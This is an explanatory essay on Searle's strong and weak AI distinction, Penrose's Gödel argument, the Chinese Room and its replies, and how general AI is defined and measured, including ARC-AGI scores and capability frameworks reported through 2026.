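# Strong and weak AI, and Penrose's argument that machines cannot match human understanding

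## What "strong AI" and "weak AI" mean

Strong AI is the claim that a computer running the right program has a mind and understands things as literally as a person does. Weak AI is the weaker claim that computers can simulate thinking and so help people study it. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) introduced these terms in 1980, in a paper that accepted weak AI and attacked strong AI. His argument concerns what it takes for symbols to mean something. In 1989 the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose went further, arguing in *The Emperor's New Mind* that no computer can even simulate everything a conscious brain does. He based his argument on Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a fixed set of axioms and rules cannot prove.

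Later writers also used "strong AI" to mean machines with human-level ability at most intellectual tasks. This differs from Searle's claim, because such a machine might or might not have a mind. Keeping "strong AI" for Searle's claim and calling these machines "general AI" avoids confusion.

### Searle's definitions

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle described weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Searle took this to mean both that the machine literally has mental states such as understanding and that its program thereby explains those states in humans.

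The example in Searle's 1980 paper was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general knowledge about restaurants. For a supporter of weak AI, the program may be a useful model of how readers fill gaps in a story. A supporter of strong AI holds that the program understood the story, and that people understand stories by doing what the program did. Searle thought Schank's work didn't support either of these strong AI claims, and he used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that no program could be enough for understanding.

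The argument rests on a distinction between simulating a thing and duplicating it. A simulation computes a description of a process. Meteorologists simulate hurricanes and economists simulate the flow of money, but the simulations produce no actual rain or money. Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, argued that a simulated mental state is not a mental state, just as a simulated explosion does not blow anything up. Duplicating a thing means building something else with the same causal powers. An artificial heart does this because it pumps blood, while a computer model of a heart does not. Searle held that brain processes cause consciousness and understanding, so anything else with a mind would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

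Searle denied that running a program could ever be what makes a machine think. He considered brains to be machines, so on his account some machines do think. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he also rejected the view that a computer could not be conscious because it is made of transistors rather than neurons.

For some activities, unlike explosions, a good enough simulation is the real thing. A simulated addition, for example, gives a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* raises the harder case of chess. Someone in a room who has never heard of the game could follow written rules for producing strings such as "N-KB3", and people outside would see good chess. It is far from obvious whether anybody or anything in the room is playing chess or only simulating it. Much of the dispute over strong AI is about whether a good enough simulation of understanding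 would be real understanding, as with addition, or only a simulation, as with an explosion.

### Minds and abilities

The distinction between general and narrow AI is independent of the one between strong and weak AI, because it concerns the range of tasks a system can do, not whether the system has a mind. A narrow system performs one kind of task or a few related kinds. A general system can do or learn most of the intellectual tasks people can, though how to measure that is a separate problem.

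A computer that could draft contracts, prove theorems, diagnose illnesses and learn an unfamiliar job in an afternoon would be general AI. Searle could accept all of these abilities and still say that nothing in the machine understood a word, because his argument doesn't limit what a computer can do. His Chinese Room thought experiment even assumes that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

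A machine could also have a mind but few abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot with the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog, but no grasp of language. If the robot's program made it conscious, strong AI would be true, even though the robot would fail at nearly everything an office worker does. A chess computer also has narrow abilities, but hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. When Penrose (1990) was writing, the chess program Deep Thought had already beaten grandmasters, relying far more on long calculation than on anything like judgement.

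Understanding may also be separate from consciousness. A critic of Searle can hold that a program produces understanding without producing any awareness. We can therefore distinguish functional understanding, which is internal structure that lets a system use what it knows correctly in new cases, from conscious understanding, which includes awareness of meaning. Searle and Penrose both mean conscious understanding.

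Sources define "strong" and "weak" AI differently, which matters when reading about Penrose's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* says many in the field aim to build artificial persons. It defines "strong" AI as the attempt to build machines with all the mental powers people have, including consciousness, and "weak" AI as the attempt to build machines that appear to have them. It lists Penrose's argument as an objection to "strong" AI. Because this definition combines human-level ability with consciousness, readers have to work out which of the two an objection challenges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* is closer to Searle's usage. It defines weak AI as the view that machines can act intelligently, and strong AI as the further view that such action can be real intelligence. Penrose follows Searle in using "strong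 AI" for the doctrine that the brain acts just as a computer does and that conscious perception comes merely from carrying out computations.

### Computation and the imitation game

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow step by step, with no insight or ingenuity. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing pictured a human clerk who works from a book of rules, may not depart from them in any detail, and never runs out of paper. A Turing machine, which he had described in 1936, is a simplified version of this clerk. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that rests on one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, lists its six basic operations: move the tape one square left, move it one square right, read the symbol under the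 head, replace that symbol, change internal state, and halt. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the machine moves along the row to the first blank square, writes a stroke and halts. A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right value for every input, and a physical process is computable if a Turing machine can work out descriptions of it to any desired accuracy. Many well-defined functions are not computable. A famous example is the halting function, which takes the number of a Turing machine and an input, and has the value 1 if that machine eventually halts on that input and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no Turing machine computes this function.

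Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine if given suitable instructions. Turing thought this undercut a common prejudice that every machine is good for only one limited purpose, which people believe because the thousands of machines they have seen are like that. One digital computer with enough storage and speed can do the work of all those machines. Universality also gives strong AI some of its appeal. If any general-purpose computer can run any program, the hardware looks irrelevant, and the pattern of information is what matters. Penrose connects this with the fact that the atoms in a human body are always being replaced while the person carries on.

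In a 1950 paper, Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who questions both and tries to tell from their typewritten answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The interrogator sees only typed answers, so the game tests the machine's behaviour, not what it is made of, how it works or whether it feels anything. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also considered the objection that a machine might give all the right answers and feel nothing. He replied that the same doubt applies to other people, whom we also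 judge by what they say and do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that Turing claimed only that passing his test would justify us in crediting a machine with thought, and that he offered no theory of what thought is. Searle considered the test inadequate because the man in the Chinese Room passes it without understanding. Penrose gave the test more weight than Searle did. He held that consciousness is an objective physical attribute that a thing has or lacks, and he compared questioning a machine to estimating the mass of a distant star from the evidence available. Until somebody has a better theory of consciousness, he thought, properly passing the test would be fairly strong evidence that a machine was conscious. He guessed that no algorithmic computer would do so, at least in the foreseeable future.

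### Penrose's four positions

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose sorted opinions about consciousness and computing into four positions. The philosopher Chalmers restates them in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), his review of the book.

| Position | Claim about awareness | Can a computer simulate the brain's relevant action? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carrying out the right computation is enough to produce it | Yes | Supporters of strong AI, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett |
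| B | The brain's physical action produces it; a simulation of that action does not | Yes | Searle |
| C | The brain's physical action produces it | No | Penrose |
| D | No scientific account, physical or computational, can explain it | Takes no position | Chalmers, together with A |

Searle and Penrose agree that computation alone does not produce a mind, but they disagree about whether a computer could simulate a brain. Of the differences in the table, this one matters most for what machines might do. If B is right, a large enough computer could work out, moment by moment, what a particular woman's brain would do next, and drive a loudspeaker accordingly. It would answer any question as she would. B therefore allows a machine that behaves exactly like a person but has no awareness.

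C rules that machine out. If the brain does something that no algorithm can reproduce, a simulation of it must eventually differ from the original. Penrose held that the difference would show in behaviour, so computation could never properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness. His reasons come from Gödel's theorem. Evidence about behaviour therefore bears on C but not on B. An ordinary computer that matched people at everything would count heavily against Penrose's position but not against Searle's. More limited successes are harder to interpret, because any finite list of answers could be stored in advance and played back. C therefore has to be a claim about an open-ended ability, and one good performance does not settle it.

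Penrose also thought that a machine has to be conscious to be properly intelligent. If he is right, an ordinary computer can have neither a mind nor the full range of human ability, so C rules out strong AI in both senses. C still allows for an artificial mind in a device that used the noncomputable physics Penrose believes the brain uses, though he would rather not call such a device a machine. As Searle observed, Penrose also has to reject weak AI, because it includes the claim that computers can simulate thinking.

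Searle's argument for the "yes" in row B does not work. He argued from the Church-Turing thesis that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely as a set of steps, and so can simulate the brain. Copeland objects that the thesis is much narrower: a Turing machine can calculate whatever a human clerk could calculate by rote, given unlimited time and paper. It doesn't cover what other physical systems do. Turing himself described imaginary machines, called O-machines, that proceed step by step but have an extra basic operation, such as delivering values of the halting function, and no Turing machine can simulate those. Copeland's objection looks right. Whether the brain can be simulated is an empirical question, and B needs support from physics and neuroscience as much as C does.

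A computer can simulate something that is not itself a computer. Searle remarks that a program can compute the path of a baseball without making the baseball a computer. Similarly, a program might accurately model what happens in a mathematician's brain without being a procedure the mathematician follows, consciously or unconsciously. Searle objects that Penrose argues against procedures of the kind people follow and then draws a conclusion about models.

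### Three questions about awareness

Chalmers points out that Penrose's list mixes three questions: what it takes to simulate the brain's physical action, what it takes to produce awareness, and what it takes to explain awareness. One can answer each question by saying that computation is enough, that physics is enough but computation is not, or that not even physics is enough, which gives 27 combinations. A, B and C concern the first two questions and D concerns only the third, so D is compatible with any of the others.

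Chalmers places several people on this grid, with some hesitation about Searle:

| | To simulate the brain | To produce awareness | To explain awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Computation | Computation | Computation |
| Chalmers | Computation | Computation | Not even physics |
| Searle | Computation | Physics | Physics |
| Penrose | Physics | Physics | Physics |
| John Eccles, a neurobiologist who believed in a soul | Not even physics | Not even physics | Not even physics |

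Chalmers's own row is the view that the right program would produce awareness, though neither the program nor the physics would explain why. He finds this no stranger than what many philosophers say about neurons, which is that a duplicate of a living brain would surely be conscious, but a complete description of its chemistry might still not explain why.

The separation creates a problem for Penrose, who presented the case for C as a case against D. Even a good argument that computers cannot simulate the brain does not show whether physics can explain awareness. The middle column is the one that matters for strong AI, which Dennett and Chalmers accept and Searle and Penrose reject. Chalmers shows that a person can accept strong AI and still find consciousness as mysterious as its opponents do.

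### Sorting the objections by level

More recently, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to consciousness in digital machines into three levels, according to which feature of a computer they concern. Level 1 concerns inputs and outputs, meaning which problems a system can solve. Level 2 concerns the algorithm, since two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Level 3 concerns the physical material and its organisation. The paper also grades each objection by force, from Degree 1 (consciousness depends on something besides computation, but digital machines could still be conscious) to Degree 3 (digital consciousness is impossible).

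Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas both use the Gödel argument to claim that human minds can reach truths no computer can. This argument is classified at Level 1, Degree 3. Penrose's suggestion about quantum processes in the brain is classified separately at Level 3, and its degree depends on whether a quantum computer counts as digital.

Campero and colleagues do not classify the Chinese Room argument because they think it needs more interpretation first. It might apply only to old-fashioned programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, or to every possible program. Searle's text favours the broad reading, since in the 1980 paper he extends his conclusion to any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena. The argument cannot belong at Level 1, because Searle grants from the start that the machine produces all the right outputs. If the letter about transistors is a fair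 guide, the argument is closer to Degree 1 than Degree 3, since a digital machine might still be conscious if something besides its program made it so.

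## Narrow and general systems: how generality is defined and measured

A chess engine is a narrow system because everything in it concerns chess. It stores the board and the legal moves, searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. None of this helps with writing a letter, or even with playing a slightly different kind of chess. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it.

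For decades most AI programs were narrow, with separate ones for chess, translation and reading handwriting. Large language models changed that. Engineers train a single model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then train it further on tasks such as coding. The resulting model can write an essay, translate it, write software and prove theorems without separate modules for translation or theorem proving. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) traces models' ability to discuss Gödel's theorem to the same training that lets them discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics.

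A system may have many abilities and still not be general, and researchers disagree about what else generality requires. Most of them call general AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing one is the best policy. With heavily biased coins, that policy may do very badly, and a more intelligent player would notice the bias and switch.

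Their formula combines an agent's results in all such environments into one score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
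- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Because there are infinitely many environments, the weights have to shrink for the sum to stay finite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is the best one. They leave out noncomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one. A chess engine has a low total because it earns very little reward outside the environments that consist of chess.

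Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but nobody can be sure it has reached it. The choice of programming language also affects the weights, because it changes the lengths of programs.

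*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This is a serious objection, because environments that take a very long program to describe, such as a hospital ward or a courtroom, count for very little in the score. An agent could perform very badly in all of them and lose almost nothing.

### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

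Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but can do less. The AI researcher François Chollet gives more weight to learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill through built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a range of tasks, with more credit for tasks unlike those it has met before. His foundation, ARC Prize, applies this idea in the ARC-AGI tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

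The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, such as completing a pattern or letting objects fall as if under gravity. In the ARC Prize competition, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

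ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the human baseline. A system's score on each level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to its own, squared, up to a maximum of 100%. If the person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine gets 1%, so trying everything at random scores almost nothing.

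The scores below come from the foundation's tests and from OpenAI. The Decoder reported the July figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026) reported the December figures in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | — |
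| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In July the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI raised the score by turning on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but ruled out software written for the benchmark. This distinction is sensible. With hand-made software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves gives it no knowledge of the game, and a person who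 forgot their plans after every move would also play badly.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the score counts only actions in the game, not the computation behind them or the model's vast earlier training. Under Chollet's 2019 definition, a system is less intelligent the more experience it needs to learn a skill. By that standard, a near-perfect score shows that the model explores new games efficiently, but not that it acquired this ability as efficiently as a person does.

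A narrow system can also do well on the grid puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small model, trained from scratch on ARC data alone, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Like Deep Blue, it can't write a letter. A concern with large models is that developers train them on similar puzzles once a format becomes public. Opus 5 came out after ARC-AGI-3's format was known. It improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with an unusual combination of rules, it did worse than the older model.

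In April 2026, when every leading model scored below 1% on the test, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within months. In September, the foundation's position was that saturating the test does not prove AGI, according to the Japanese news site ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化*. Both statements are reasonable, since the test's games are small closed worlds. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

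### Performance against breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and breadth. The lowest level of AI performance is "Emerging". "Competent" means matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must perform most tasks at the given level, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI".

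The grid makes it easy to distinguish a broad but mediocre system from a narrow but brilliant one. It is less useful for systems of intermediate breadth, because it has only two columns for breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality instead. A system's level also depends on which tasks the raters include, and the grid has no agreed list of tasks.

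*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, lists ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The paper proposes that testers give private tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions. They would then report the percentage of people the machine beats on each ability.

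The result is a profile instead of a single score. The profile covers the whole system, including any built-in tools, which favours the provider's own setup in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. So far, the published profiles are of hypothetical systems. The paper finds large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Scoring models on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it includes scores for AI systems. Its list of ten abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people perform on different mental tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

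| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination few people would expect in a person. The table makes such gaps easy to see, but it covers only abilities on which psychologists test people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition requires breadth across subjects but not the ability to transfer knowledge to new conditions, which Chollet cares about most. The equal weights are also a choice, and they make speed at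 simple tasks count as much as reasoning.

Adding up the points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system that scored 95 out of 100 on eight abilities and 10 on the other two, say long-term memory storage and visual processing, would average 78, but it would score only 10 if judged by its weakest ability. A second system that scored 70 on all ten would get 70 by either measure.

| System | Average | Weakest ability |
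|---|---|---|
| 95 on eight abilities, 10 on two | 78 | 10 |
| The same, with the eight raised to 100 | 82 | 10 |
| The same, with the two raised to 60 instead | 88 | 60 |
| 70 on all ten | 70 | 70 |

If the pass mark is an average of 75, the uneven system passes and the even one fails. If passing instead requires at least 50 on every ability, the results are reversed. Perfecting the eight strong abilities raises the average but doesn't change the lowest score.

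*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index close to the stricter rule. The index scores each family of abilities by the system's worst result on any set of tests in that family, and each level has a threshold for every family.

The stricter rule suits a job that needs every ability. An assistant who forgets each day's instructions overnight can't run an office, however good their mathematics. But the rule makes a poor definition of intelligence, since a blind mathematician would score zero. The average is a better guide to a system's usefulness when people can divide up the work and cover for its gaps.

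### The best systems of late 2026

Aaronson wrote in September that AIs outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge". General models have also begun to beat narrow systems at the tasks those systems were built for. Claude Fable 5.2 outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to an Anthropic report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

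In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick tried the same model on a deliberately varied set of jobs. From one prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also screened 22 business ideas and developed one into a plan that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. It wrote a research paper on company registration fees that he found, on a first read, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

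The model's weaknesses were mostly in judgement. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When Mollick asked for an enjoyable website about a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game. Each problem took minutes to fix once he pointed it out, but the model hadn't found any of them itself. Mollick judged the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer.

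These were one person's trials, but Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, is highly capable at reviewing literature and at computation. The model also overestimates how new a small variation on existing work is. A more intelligent model can also be less useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra smarter than what came before but a step back in many practical ways.

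The best models of late 2026 are general AI, or very close to it, for computer tasks whose results people can check. The case is weaker for long projects that require deciding what matters and what to leave out. None of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten headings covers this judgement, so a model might score close to 100 without it.

### Scores and minds

All these measures score what a system does. For Legg and Hutter, an agent is a rule that turns histories into actions, which can be an algorithm or "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Two agents that always act alike get the same score, whatever happens inside them. Burnell and colleagues likewise look at what a system can accomplish, not how. Even metacognition counts only as performance, so a machine could show it by reporting low confidence in the answers it gets wrong, with or without any awareness of doubt.

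Good results on unfamiliar tasks are evidence of functional understanding, but they cannot show whether strong AI is true, because Searle and his opponents could both accept every score in the tables above.

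## Searle's Chinese Room and the replies to it

According to strong AI, running the right program is enough for understanding. Because no test score can show whether this is true, Searle argued against it with a thought experiment that assumes the machine gets a perfect score. He thought a good way to test a theory of mind was to imagine one's own mind working as the theory describes, so he imagined running such a program himself, by hand.

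### Inside the room

A man who knows English but no Chinese sits in a locked room. Chinese writing looks like meaningless squiggles to him, and he might not be able to tell it from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English. They have names for everything that passes through the room, but he doesn't know the names.

| In the room | What the man does | What the people outside call it |
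|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese | Keeps it to refer to | The script (background knowledge, for instance about restaurants) |
| Second batch | Matches its symbols with those in the first | The story |
| Third batch | Matches its symbols with those in the first two | The questions |
| English rules | Follows them | The program |
| Symbols he hands back | Picks the ones the rules specify | The answers |

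The rules identify each symbol only by its shape, which is all that "formal" means in this argument. Suppose the story is the one about the burned hamburger, and the question is whether the customer ate it. The man compares shapes, follows the rules and hands out the Chinese for "no". He doesn't know that he has read a story, that it was about food or that anyone asked him a question.

After a while, his answers in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To them, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English.

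Searle drew two conclusions, one against each of strong AI's two claims. First, he concluded that the program does not produce understanding. The man has the program, the inputs and the outputs, and he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. Second, he concluded that the program does not explain how people understand stories, since it can run without any understanding. Searle admitted that he had not disproved the idea that understanding English is just more symbol-shuffling, but he found it incredible and saw no evidence for it.

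Some critics objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, and said he understood English well, French less well and German worse. But he understood no Chinese at all, just as his car understood nothing, and his argument needed only that clear case.

Others suggest that the man might understand Chinese without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Larry Hauser, who objects that seeming to understand nothing is not the same as understanding nothing. But the man also couldn't translate the story into English, or point to a hamburger if asked to in Chinese, so it is hard to maintain that he understands. Most of the dispute is about what follows from his lack of understanding.

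### The argument in three axioms

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument in a more general form:

- **Axiom 1.** Computer programs are formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape, or syntax.
- **Axiom 2.** Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, so they have meaning, or semantics.
- **Axiom 3.** Syntax by itself is not the same thing as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
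- **Conclusion.** Programs by themselves are not minds and are not enough to produce them.

Few people dispute the second axiom. The Chinese Room is meant to support the third. In *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply in the same issue of Scientific American, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) said that the third axiom carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion. Supporters of strong AI believe that the right kind of symbol-handling, connected to the right inputs and outputs, produces meaning, and Axiom 3 is simply the denial of that belief.

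Searle answered that he had spent little time defending the axiom because it was a logical truth. In his example, the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. Nothing about the symbols' shapes makes one reading right and the others wrong, so Searle concluded that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

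This is convincing for shapes on paper. But someone could also read the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as chess moves, and her thoughts would still be about hamburgers. Searle needs to explain why her brain activity has a meaning of its own and the activity in the room does not. The chess example assumes this difference, so it can't be evidence for it.

The first axiom also needs care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parody by Chalmers in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The argument confuses the recipe with the baking. Dennett likewise points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. Strong AI is about running programs, which are physical processes.

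Searle replied that real computers do have physical effects, such as giving off heat and humming, but that these come from the hardware, which supporters of strong AI say doesn't matter. Their claim, he argued, must therefore be about the abstract symbols, which cause nothing except the next step of the program.

That leaves out a third possibility, which Chalmers and others accept, that minds depend on a pattern of cause and effect. All machines that run a given program share such a pattern, whether they consist of silicon chips or water pipes. The states of their parts depend on one another in the same way, including in situations that never arise. This pattern is physical, but it doesn't depend on any particular material. The three axioms don't exclude this possibility, so they don't amount to a proof, and the argument is only as strong as the thought experiment behind the third axiom.

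### The systems reply

The most common reply to the Chinese Room is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it. He does the job of a computer's processor. The system also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and his scratch paper.

Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The man still doesn't understand Chinese. Since the whole system is now just a part of him, Searle argued, it can't understand Chinese either.

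The last step does not follow, because a part of a person may do something that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Copeland's example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in the brain may solve tensor equations to guide the hand, although most cricketers couldn't solve one if asked. Similarly, the part of the man that handles Chinese might understand it even though he doesn't.

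Searle replied to this version too, saying that the two parts of the man are nothing alike. The English part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He added that by the same reasoning his stomach would understand too, since its inputs and outputs could be described as information.

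The stomach is a poor comparison because the Chinese part of the man would give sensible answers to an enormous range of questions, including ones nobody has asked yet. A stomach can't do that, however we describe its contents. Searle's other point is fair, because the systems reply doesn't explain why the whole system would understand.

The related virtual mind reply holds that the running program creates a new mind, which is neither the man nor the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument for it by the philosopher David Cole. Suppose people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will describe the character the program produces, with its own memories and opinions, rather than the man. One program might produce two characters, one who speaks only Chinese and one who speaks only Korean, each with a different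 life story. Their traits contradict each other, so they can't both be traits of the man, or of the system. On this view, if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than the man, so his own ignorance of the language doesn't settle whether anyone there understands it.

Penrose finds this very implausible. He imagines a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and doubts that carrying out an algorithm could create a disembodied understanding that does not affect the consciousness of the people carrying it out.

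Cole's argument shows that the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing understands Chinese, but it doesn't establish that a second mind exists. A novelist's characters also have memories and opinions that aren't the novelist's, and they aren't actual minds. At this point Searle hasn't refuted strong AI, but his critics haven't given a positive reason to believe it.

### Robots and simulated brains

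Other critics agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but think that a different system would. Those who make the robot reply argue that the computer lacks contact with the world. People know what hamburgers are because they have seen and eaten them. These critics would therefore put the computer inside a robot with a camera, and with arms and legs that the program controls.

Searle imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that connecting the symbols to the world through the man is the wrong kind of connection. A different kind might still give the symbols meaning.

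Fodor's objection is a good one, but it defends machine understanding, not strong AI's claim that the right program is enough. Searle pointed out that anybody who gives the robot reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. The question of contact with the world comes up again with language models, which learn mostly from text.
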